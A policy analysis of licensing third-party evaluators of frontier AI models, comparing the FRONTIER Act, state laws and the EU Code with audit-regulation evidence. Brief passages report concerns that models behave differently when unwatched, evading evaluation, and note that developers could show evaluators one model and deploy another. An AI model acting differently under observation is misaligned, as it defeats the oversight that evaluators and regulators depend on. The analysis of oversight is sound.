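| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing authority | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
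| Developers that need an IVO | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Work reserved for IVOs | Compliance audit and assessment of the developer's plan | Assessment of the plan only |
| Frequency | Audit and assessment twice a year | Yearly audit; IVO report at least every six months |
| Fees | From IVOs and large developers, for CAISI's costs | From large developers, for a register of developers |
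| IVO's immunity | Claims of loss from a model it has audited | Claims of loss from catastrophic risks, with a narrow exception |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the June draft's twice-yearly schedule and three-year expiry. The section-by-section summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the draft's immunity clause.

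The new thresholds move some companies out of the licensed system and bring others into the ordinary audit. A developer that earns $1 billion a year and has spent $6 billion on AI over three years would have needed an IVO under the June draft but would need only the yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act. A developer that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion would have needed no outside audit under the June draft but would now need a yearly one. This concentrates scarce IVOs on the biggest companies, but it also means that no licensed evaluator would examine a mid-sized developer whose model might be just as dangerous.

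The change in fees would make the licensing office's funding less secure. Under the June draft, CAISI could have set fees to recover its costs and kept them in a separate fund, which it could spend without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money. The fees would have added to the $100 million a year that the draft authorised. The July bill authorises no money, and its only fee covers the cost of registering developers. The licensing office would therefore depend on yearly appropriations and face the political risks that CAISI already faces.

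Dropping the fee on IVOs helps small evaluators, for which even a modest charge could matter. Congress could keep IVOs exempt and restore the fee on developers, which can more easily afford it.

Both versions rely on private verifiers. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same technology as the developers. That is plausible for hiring and pay, but UK AISI has shown that a government body can do good technical work with enough money. The argument may therefore reflect CAISI's small budget as much as anything inherent in government.

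### Immunity for licensed verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue an IVO for losses that resulted from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, if it held a licence at the time. The protection would cover claims under federal and state law and would continue even if the IVO later lost its licence.

The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It requires that a person acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed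 its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The victim also could not demand documents from the IVO until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss.

Under the bill, an IVO that was careless, even grossly so, would owe nothing. An IVO that deliberately hid a flaw which then enabled a cyber attack costing $5 billion would also owe nothing, if nobody was badly hurt. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but only developers can be fined for breaking its verification rules. A dishonest IVO would lose its licence and might face prosecution under general laws against lying to the government.

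The first argument for immunity is the size of the possible claims. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A non-profit with 50 staff could not pay such a claim and might not find an insurer to cover it. Without immunity, cautious evaluators might refuse the work, leaving it to large consultancies and firms with little to lose. If evaluators were immune, victims could still sue the developer, which made the model and has far more money.

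Immunity also weakens the incentive to report honestly. In the earlier inequality, *L* is what an evaluator loses if someone exposes a false clean report. Immunity removes damages from *L*, leaving only the possible loss of the evaluator's licence, other clients and reputation. Evaluators would also no longer need insurance against these claims, so insurers would have no reason to inspect their work or charge careless evaluators more.

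The immunity clause weakens deterrence most for wealthy evaluators, which need the protection least. Suppose a catastrophe causes $1 billion in damage and a false report has a 10% chance of being exposed. An evaluator with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million in court, so immunity reduces its expected cost of a false report by only $500,000. For a consultancy that could pay the full $1 billion, immunity reduces that cost by up to $100 million.

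Small evaluators seem to need some protection from lawsuits if they are to take part, but the bill gives more than they need. A cap on liability would be better. Congress could limit claims to, say, ten times the fee for the assessment and require insurance up to that amount. An IVO that charged $3 million could then lose at most $30 million, a risk an insurer could price. The law could remove the cap for fraud and keep the early hearing on dismissal, since the legal costs of even a hopeless lawsuit can ruin a small organisation.

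Immunity might also have a side effect on the yearly audits, because the auditors need no licence and would get no protection. The bill passes the IVO's duties on to subcontractors but doesn't expressly pass on its immunity, so their position is unclear too. The small specialists that the subcontracting clause is supposed to help could end up more exposed to liability than the IVO that hired them.

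### State measures

Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to the federal bill. It requires yearly third-party audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Much like the FRONTIER Act's rules for ordinary audits, it makes audits compulsory without setting up a licensing system for auditors. DLA Piper notes that the frontier model laws in California and New York don't require outside audits. In June, the law firm expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign SB 315 soon. By September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws.

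California's two laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern evaluators. SB 813 began as a proposal much like Fathom's. In an early version from 2025, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. The federal bill protects the verifier instead. Protecting the developer encourages it to volunteer for certification, but if a certificate is mistaken, victims could be unable to sue anyone successfully.

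AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. In the version its supporters proposed in 2025, a state agency would publish auditors' disclosures and accept reports of misconduct. Customers and journalists could then look up an auditor's record, but the record would not show that the auditor could test a frontier model.

Connecticut has chosen a voluntary pilot of independent verification. The pilot could show whether verifiers and developers can work together under public supervision. It would show less about reluctant developers, because the companies that volunteer are likely to be the most cooperative.

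Virginia's law directs state officials to study the feasibility and effects of an IVO system but imposes no duties on developers or evaluators, according to DLA Piper.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, could override some of these measures. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Illinois's audits clearly fall under third-party auditing, although courts might have to decide what "new" means. California's register would have a better chance of surviving, because it places duties on auditors rather than developers. Virginia's study would not be affected. The July bill has no end date for this provision, whereas the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

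### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses this risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that doesn't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

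Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter commit to testing such a model themselves and to having independent outside evaluators test it. The Code allows two exceptions. A developer may skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had a full risk assessment. It may also go ahead without outside evaluation if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

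Under the Code, a qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the relevant risk, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets. To count as independent, it may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and the developer may not control its conclusions. The developer first judges whether an evaluator meets these requirements. No public authority has to approve the evaluator beforehand, but the European AI Office can question the developer's judgement afterwards. The Office's July 2026 proposal to score evaluators would give it a more consistent basis for doing so.

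A developer that relies on the second exception must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, it may still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, because otherwise a shortage of biologists could block a harmless product. But a developer could make a search fail by offering too little money, time or access. The AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the terms of the offer and the reasons evaluators gave for declining. The Code also requires signatories to give enough outside evaluators free access to models already on the market. This should help evaluators that no developer has hired, but it comes after the public has started using the model.

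### The measures compared

The table is current as of December 2026. In the payment column, "Developer" includes cases where the measure does not specify who pays and the developer hires the evaluator.

| Measure | Compulsory for developers? | Qualification | Who selects | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Yes, if very large | Licence | Developer | Developer | Bill in the House |
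| FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | Yes, if large | Competence, but no licence | Developer | Developer | Bill in the House |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, if large | Licence | Developer | Developer | Draft, replaced by separate bills |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | No licence | Developer | Developer | Passed; signature expected in June |
| California SB 813 | No, in the 2025 version | State designation, in the 2025 version | Developer | Developer | Enacted in September |
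| California AB 1405 | No | Registration | Auditor's client | Auditor's client | Enacted in September |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Set by the pilot | Set by the pilot | Set by the pilot | Voluntary pilot |
| Virginia study | No | None | Nobody | Nobody | Enacted |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but signatories commit to it | Criteria in the Code | Developer | Developer | In use |

As of December 2026, none of these measures had required evaluators of frontier models to hold a licence, and none had created a pooled fund to pay them. California's new statutes normally take effect on 1 January, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. New York's charge on developers, which also starts in January, will fund the state's own office. Even the FRONTIER Act would leave evaluators dependent on the companies they assess.

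### The prospects in Congress

Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and had said the pieces of the original package could be combined for a floor vote in December. The 3 November elections changed those plans. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

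Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to introduce it again. The Democrat Frank Pallone will probably become chairman of Energy and Commerce, the bill's main committee (Keith 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

Trahan is already rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so states could demand more of developers. It would also widen the duty to report safety incidents and set new disclosure and audit rules for developers on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors with few people involved.

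The change to state powers addresses the main complaint about the June draft. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that groups including Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, criticised the draft's limits on state law, while two technology industry associations supported the draft. Leading House Democrats on AI policy said that the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Allowing stricter state laws could win their support, but it would also remove much of what attracted Republicans and developers to a single national rule.

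Democrats cannot pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

Outside auditing may be one of the easier parts to agree on. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. Support for auditing does not settle who should pay or choose the auditors, and both versions of Trahan and Obernolte's proposal left the choice of auditor to the developer.

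## Whether a licence makes evaluators better

Licensing costs money and keeps some organisations out of the work, so it has to improve evaluations enough to justify that. The main argument that licensing would improve evaluations assumes that buyers and the public can't judge how good an evaluation was, even afterwards, and that careful work costs more than careless work. If both are true, a careless evaluator can undercut a careful one without anyone noticing the difference in quality, and careful evaluators have to cut corners or leave.

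### Why careless evaluators might win

In economics, a credence good is one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, describe the auditing of company accounts as essentially a credence good for outside investors. Evaluations of frontier models are credence goods too. If a model passes its tests and then causes no disaster, the evaluator may have done excellent work, or the model may have been harmless anyway.

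The premise about cost is also plausible, because building good tools around a model and trying many lines of attack takes a lot of skilled people's time. But today's evaluators hardly compete on price. METR, for example, charges nothing. The argument fits the market that a law like the FRONTIER Act would create, where developers would have to buy an audit every year and some would want the cheapest one that satisfied the law.

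Factories in Gujarat paid far less for pollution audits than proper ones cost, even though the regulator had certified the auditors. A licence evidently doesn't stop careless work if nobody checks the holder's work afterwards.

### Leland's model of minimum standards

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden differences in quality can ruin a market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, and the price falls further.

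Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, modelled whether a minimum quality standard could repair a market where buyers know only the average quality and better sellers need a higher price to stay. A standard that excludes the worst sellers raises the average, so buyers will pay more, and the higher price brings good sellers back. But the standard also removes cheap services that some buyers would have been happy with. It is most likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, would buy almost as much at a higher price and place little value on poor service, and when good quality is cheap to provide.

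A small example with invented figures shows both possibilities. Ten evaluators can each do one assessment a year. A careful assessment costs $3 million and is worth $5 million to the people who use it. A careless one costs $1 million and is worth $1.5 million, because it still catches obvious problems. Buyers can't tell the two kinds apart, so they pay at most the average value. The last two columns give the total value of the assessments minus their cost.

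| Careful and careless evaluators | Value of a careless assessment | Average value | Net benefit without a standard | Net benefit if a standard excludes careless evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | $1.5 million | $2.9 million | $3 million | $8 million |
| 6 and 4 | $1.5 million | $3.6 million | $14 million | $12 million |
| 6 and 4 | $0.5 million | $3.2 million | $10 million | $12 million |

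With four careful evaluators and six careless ones, buyers will pay at most $2.9 million for an assessment. That is less than a careful assessment costs, so the careful evaluators leave, and the careless ones produce a net benefit of $500,000 each. A standard that excludes careless evaluators more than doubles the total benefit, even though it reduces the number of assessments from six to four.

With six careful evaluators, the price is high enough to keep the careful ones in business without a standard. Excluding the careless evaluators then loses four assessments that were worth slightly more than they cost. If careless assessments give people false confidence and are worth only $500,000 each, excluding them helps again. This case may be the most relevant to frontier models, since a false clean report might lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

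A government can also set the standard too high. In the earlier market with four careful evaluators, suppose the government required so much extra work that an assessment cost $4.8 million and was worth $5.2 million. Each of the four would then add only $400,000, for a total of $1.6 million. With no standard, the six careless evaluators would have added $3 million.

Leland thought a profession setting its own standard would probably set it too high. Suppose two of the four careful evaluators write the standard so that only they can meet it. The net benefit falls from $8 million to $4 million, but the two evaluators can now charge almost $5 million for work that costs them $3 million. Developers would want a low standard, because it gives them cheaper and more lenient evaluators. A government should therefore be careful about adopting a standard that either group wrote.

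### Objections to the model

A licence may not be the best remedy even if it helps. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably be better. Certification shows buyers which sellers meet the standard but lets the others keep working, so buyers can still choose a cheaper one. This argument is good when the buyer wants quality, but a developer that wants a mild report may prefer an uncertified evaluator, so certification would do little unless customers or the law required it.

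In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed with Leland that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. But he found that Leland's case for licensing no longer holds generally if better suppliers have lower opportunity costs, meaning that they give up less by staying in the market. Most good evaluators probably give up more, because developers would pay them well. But some would work for modest pay because they care about safety, and they are less likely to leave when prices fall.

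Jonathan Berk, an economist at Stanford, and his co-author argue that standards can hurt consumers even when they drive out charlatans. Berk told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that prices fall when a market contains charlatans, which compensates buyers for the risk, while standards reduce competition and raise prices. That may be true for someone choosing a financial adviser, but most of the people a dangerous model would harm did not buy the evaluation, so a lower price would not compensate them.

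A larger difference between these models and frontier AI is that Leland's buyers want good quality but can't recognise it, while a developer may recognise a weak evaluation and choose it for that reason. This makes a minimum standard more useful, because careful work won't bring evaluators higher prices or more demand. It also limits what a licence can do, since a competent licensed evaluator would still have the incentive, described by the inequality on bias, to soften its findings.

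### Dangerous access and legal recognition

There are two further reasons to license evaluators of frontier models, neither of which depends on Leland's model. The first is that an evaluator is a security risk, however good its tests are. To find out how much a model could help someone build a weapon, an evaluator often needs a version without safeguards, because the ordinary version would refuse to help. Anyone who broke into the evaluator's systems or bribed its staff might then be able to use that version too.

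An evaluator will tend to spend too little on security, because most of the harm from a leak would fall on other people. Developers already require security controls in their contracts, but a developer can also use security as an excuse to keep out a critic. A public standard would make that harder, since a developer would need a specific reason to refuse an evaluator that met it.

Anthropic proposes a legal duty instead. Evaluators and other outsiders with access that could be misused would have to protect that access in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. This duty could exist without a licence, and it would cover a consultant or university that never applied for one. But a fine can't undo a leak, so it makes sense to inspect evaluators before they receive the most dangerous access. A government could require approval only for that access and exempt evaluators that test only public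 chatbots.

The other reason is legal. A law that requires an evaluation by a "qualified" evaluator has to define who qualifies, or a developer could satisfy it by hiring almost anyone. If an agency decides this case by case after the evaluation, an honest developer may learn too late that its evaluator didn't qualify, and face a penalty.

A licence would make clear in advance which evaluators the government recognises, and would make it harder for officials to reject an evaluator because they disliked its findings. But a public list of approved evaluators or a clear set of criteria could do this too. If evaluators need legal recognition, a government must set some standard for granting it, but that need doesn't determine how high the standard should be.

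### American auditors under registration and inspection

The best evidence on what happens when a government takes over regulation of a profession that checks others' work comes from American company auditors. Before 2002 the profession regulated itself through peer review. Every three years, each firm that audited listed companies was reviewed by another audit firm of its choice. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that firms were significantly more likely to change reviewers after an unfavourable opinion. In December 2001 Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron.

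The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and requires every firm that audits a company listed in the United States to register with it. Registration is a fairly light entry test that mostly involves disclosure. The PCAOB also inspects registered firms by examining a sample of their audits, every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and every three years for smaller ones.

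DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, counted more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients that stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and those that had been reviewed or inspected had received worse reports. The auditors that took over their clients were more likely to issue going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections improved auditing by encouraging weak firms to leave.

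Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, reached a different result by looking at how much clients seemed to adjust their reported profits and how likely those clients were to correct their accounts later. By these measures, the small auditors that left were no worse than the small firms that took over their clients. Avoiding peer review shows that a firm dislikes scrutiny, and a going-concern warning may show only that an auditor is cautious. The exits may well have improved auditing, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might assume from the number of departures.

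These studies also can't separate the effect of registration from the effect of inspection. A small firm might have left because it didn't want to register, because it feared inspectors, or because other parts of the same law made audits more expensive.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found a way to isolate the effect of inspection. Foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States also have to register with the PCAOB, which is supposed to inspect them, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Blind Spots*, an earlier version of the study, explains that American data alone wasn't enough because every American auditor of a listed company was subject to inspection, and inspections began alongside other parts of the law.

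Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that didn't. Auditors subject to inspection issued going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before the PCAOB began inspecting. The result held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. Auditors in both groups had to register, so registration can't easily explain the difference.

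Governments didn't decide at random whether to admit inspectors, so something else about those countries might have changed at the same time. But other studies found similar results. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied clients in 55 countries that weren't listed in the US but used PCAOB-registered auditors. Audits of these clients improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. The PCAOB wasn't responsible for these clients, so the auditors seem to have changed how they worked in general.

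Experience in China suggests that registering auditors does not ensure good work if nobody inspects them. The PCAOB tried for more than a decade to gain access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, and succeeded only in 2022. Its first inspections found flaws in all four audits reviewed at KPMG Huazhen in Beijing and three of the four reviewed at PwC in Hong Kong, CFO Dive reported. An inspection in Hong Kong also uncovered widespread cheating on PwC's internal training tests, according to Bloomberg Tax. Eight audits are a very small sample, and inspectors tend to pick risky ones, but registration had not prevented the flaws or the cheating.

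Inspection also seems to improve the auditors that stay. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' financial controls, and charged higher fees, after inspectors identified more deficiencies in such audits. The additional adverse opinions went to companies that deserved them, so the auditors hadn't simply become more cautious.

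Investors noticed the change. Gipper and colleagues measured how much a given surprise in a company's profits moved its share price over the three days around the earnings announcement. The price should move more if investors trust the accounts more. The response grew by almost 20% for clients of large American auditors compared with clients of foreign auditors that the PCAOB had not yet inspected.

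They found a similar effect among small auditors, which the PCAOB inspected at different times over three years. The timing of these inspections overlapped very little with that of the law's other provisions, so those are unlikely to explain the result. However, the study measures investors' trust, and investors can trust accounts that are wrong. Gipper had held a fellowship at the PCAOB and Leuz had advised it, though the PCAOB didn't fund the study.

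The PCAOB's published reports were less useful for comparing auditors. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 of them, of which 250 listed no weaknesses, and found that auditors with bad reports didn't lose clients. The reports gave no overall rating, and the PCAOB had to keep criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixed the problem within 12 months. Under the old system, peer review reports included both an overall rating and criticism of quality controls, and clients responded to them. A licensing authority would therefore do well to publish an overall judgement of each AI evaluator.

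Together, the studies offer much stronger evidence for inspection than for the entry test. A law on AI evaluators that examined applicants thoroughly but then rarely checked their work would put the emphasis in the wrong place. The FRONTIER Act comes uncomfortably close to doing this because it sets no minimum number of repeat assessments.

### The PIP breast implants

Government approval of an assessor did not prevent one of Europe's best-known medical device frauds. Under European law, a manufacturer can sell a high-risk device only after a "notified body" has assessed it. National governments approve and supervise these bodies, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, used TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, as its notified body. In 2010, French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial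 silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

The law at the time required TÜV Rheinland to examine the implant's design file, approve PIP's quality control system and visit regularly to check that PIP followed it. It allowed surprise visits but didn't require them. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Purchasing records might have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made.

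A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left national law to determine when patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. French courts disagreed for several years, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it.

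The PIP fraud shows that an assessor can do roughly what its approval requires and still miss the danger. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often approved assessors fail, and PIP's payments to its assessor may have contributed to this failure as much as the weak rules did. The European Union has since required notified bodies to make surprise visits at least once every five years.

A developer could deceive an evaluator in much the same way, by providing one version of a model for testing and deploying another. A licence should therefore require evaluators to check that the model they tested is the one deployed, and to repeat some tests without warning after release. It should also let them see internal records when something looks wrong. An evaluator that only reviews the developer's documents could be deceived as TÜV Rheinland was.

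### Whether a licensor could recognise good work

PCAOB inspectors check auditors' work against detailed standards, and AI evaluation doesn't have such standards yet. Even in auditing, critics complained that the PCAOB had given up expertise for independence when it replaced practising auditors with its own inspectors, although the inspectors averaged 12 years in the profession. A new AI licensing office would struggle to hire anyone with comparable experience.

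The share of licence holders who are good evaluators depends heavily on the accuracy of the entry test. Suppose half of all applicants are good evaluators. The trial with ten planted problems described earlier would pass 88% of the good ones and 17% of the weak ones, so about 84% of licence holders would be good. If the planted problems were a poor guide to real ones, the trial might pass 60% of good evaluators and 40% of weak ones. Only 60% of licence holders would then be good, little better than the 50% expected from choosing applicants at random, and the authority would turn away two in five good applicants.

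Researchers give reasons to fear the second case. AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they think nobody is watching. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, said it was hard to tell at any given moment whether evaluations were sufficient.

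Stosz still considers evaluations among the industry's best evidence about safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who doubts that results apply far beyond the conditions tested, thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Evaluators can evidently learn important things with present methods, but a licensor has the harder problem of predicting which evaluators will do so with the next model.

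Fathom suggests judging evaluators by results. It praises the FRONTIER Act for letting competing verifiers improve their own methods and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This approach avoids writing today's uncertain methods into law. But serious failures should be rare, so it would take a long time to judge an evaluator's quality from its record.

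Suppose one model in 20 has a catastrophic flaw, which a careful evaluator misses 10% of the time and a careless one misses half the time. After evaluating 20 models each, the careless evaluator would have about a 40% chance of having missed at least one flaw, and the careful one about 10%. Even if every missed flaw came to light, most careless evaluators would still have a clean record. An authority could tell careful evaluators from careless ones sooner by counting smaller mistakes, such as missing weaknesses in a model's safeguards that other testers find soon after its release.

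A licensor can start by checking an evaluator's independence, security and records, which it already knows how to do. It can add tests of competence as methods improve, starting with hacking.

A licence limited in this way would address the security argument and settle whose evaluations count legally. It would do much less about Leland's problem, because an independent, secure and well-organised evaluator can still run poor tests. It could make the problem worse if the public took "licensed" to mean "competent". The licence should therefore state which qualities the authority has checked and which it hasn't.

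The authority could also learn to judge evaluators' competence if developers had to preserve old versions of their models. It could retest those models a year or two later with better methods and compare the results with the original reports. It would then find out which evaluators had missed problems that their own methods could have revealed, without waiting for a disaster. This would be expensive, and developers would object to storing dangerous models, but a few models a year might be enough to start with.

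## Whether licensing would shrink the field or put it under control

A licence based on the right criteria would still do harm if too few evaluators could get one, or if officials used it to control what evaluators publish. Critics also expect licensing to protect established firms, shut out independent testers and preserve outdated methods. How serious these problems become depends largely on what work the law reserves for licence holders and how much discretion it gives the licensing authority.

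### How many evaluators a compulsory scheme would need

The amount of work a scheme creates depends on how many developers it covers, how many assessments each must have per year, and how many staff-months each assessment takes (a staff-month is one person working full-time for a month). The table gives estimates of the work required for the IVO reports and yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act.

| | Low | Middle | High |
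|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that need an IVO | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| IVO reports per developer each year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Staff-months per report | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Developers that need a yearly audit | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Staff-months per audit | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Total staff-months a year | 248 | 984 | 2,880 |
| Full-time staff | 21 | 82 | 240 |

The low case starts from the count of roughly five frontier labs in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's policy proposals. The high case allows for new companies. The best clue to the labour involved is that six METR employees work inside Anthropic. Over six months they would provide 36 staff-months, and other evaluators would still have to cover risks such as biological weapons, so the middle case assumes 60 staff-months, or ten people working for six months. The audit figures are guesses,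 since no frontier developer has yet had to undergo a legally required yearly audit.

There is no good count of the people who could do this work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and Vals AI has about 30. Suppose the private specialists have 200 employees in total, and half test models or review safety claims while the rest do research or run the organisations. The middle case would then need 82 of those 100 evaluators, including 70 for the work reserved for IVOs. If the licence or its conflict-of-interest rules excluded 40 of the 100, the remaining 60 would be too few even for the reserved work.

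An IVO could also report more often than every six months. If each reported every three months with the same effort per report, the middle case would need 140 people for IVO work alone. But some of the work already happens voluntarily, and METR's assessments of Anthropic might count towards the legal requirement.

Skilled staff would probably be harder to find than money. If each person cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, 82 people would cost about $33 million, roughly a sixth of what Accenture alone plans to invest each year. A large consultancy could hire 82 people quickly, but it would struggle to find that many who could tell whether a model was hiding its abilities, because developers want to hire the same people. The supply objection is therefore strongest in a scheme's first few years, before evaluators have time to train more staff.

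### Whether to fund evaluators before licensing them

One reply is to build up the field first and license it later. The European technology policy think tank interface has asked the European AI Office and EU member states to fund evaluators through competitions, grants and other means, so that capacity can meet growing demand. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, described below, also includes grants for new assessors.

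Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* calls the field "dramatically under-invested" compared with similar industries, though Fathom promotes licensed verification and so has an interest in more funding for it. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that professions such as financial auditing built their standards and oversight over decades, usually after market failures and crises. A law that required a mature profession of AI evaluators within 18 months would allow far less time than auditing took.

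But grants don't guarantee customers, and an evaluator that expects no steady work has little reason to hire permanent staff. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that a statute should first require an assessment and that officials should then write the minimum criteria. Otherwise, legislators could wait indefinitely for a standard that nobody has a strong reason to finish.

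A legislature could combine the two approaches by passing the duty with a fixed starting date, paying grants immediately and leaving the detailed licensing criteria to a later regulation. Evaluators could then recruit for work they knew was coming. There would still be a gap if the same law cancelled state rules on its first day. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that states could lose their laws before the federal system that replaces them can function. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November, would reduce that danger by keeping stricter state laws in force.

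Provisional licences would let evaluators start sooner. An authority could grant one for 18 months to any applicant that passed checks on its independence, security and records. The authority would then repeat a larger share of the new evaluator's tests than it would for an established one. But if the evaluator has done mediocre work by the end of the 18 months and three developers depend on it, the authority will be tempted to extend its licence.

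The FRONTIER Act instead delays the duty until a year after the first suitable licence is granted. A stricter version could wait until licensed evaluators had enough staff for every covered developer. However, developers could postpone their own assessments by hiring away evaluators' staff. A fixed final date would prevent this, and a government body would assess any developer that could not find an IVO. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that having government assess so few labs could be faster and more independent than building a private market. CAISI would need far more money to do this well.

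### Whether licences would protect established firms

The history of credit rating agencies shows how official recognition can protect the firms that already have it. In 1975 the SEC began to use ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch from the start but did not define the term. Other agencies had to ask SEC staff for a letter agreeing to treat them as recognised.

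The staff looked mainly at whether an agency already had national acceptance among the big users of ratings. A new agency could hardly win that acceptance while its ratings didn't count under the SEC's rules. Over the next 25 years the SEC recognised only four more agencies, and mergers had reduced the total to three again by the end of 2000. Egan-Jones, which charges investors, applied in 1998 and was not recognised until late 2007.

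It owed that recognition to the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which replaced the letters with a registration procedure. Applicants generally needed three years' experience and statements from large investors that used their ratings. The SEC had 90 days to register an applicant or begin proceedings to refuse it, and Congress barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The number of recognised agencies rose from five to ten within about two years, but the three largest still accounted for well over 90% of outstanding ratings.

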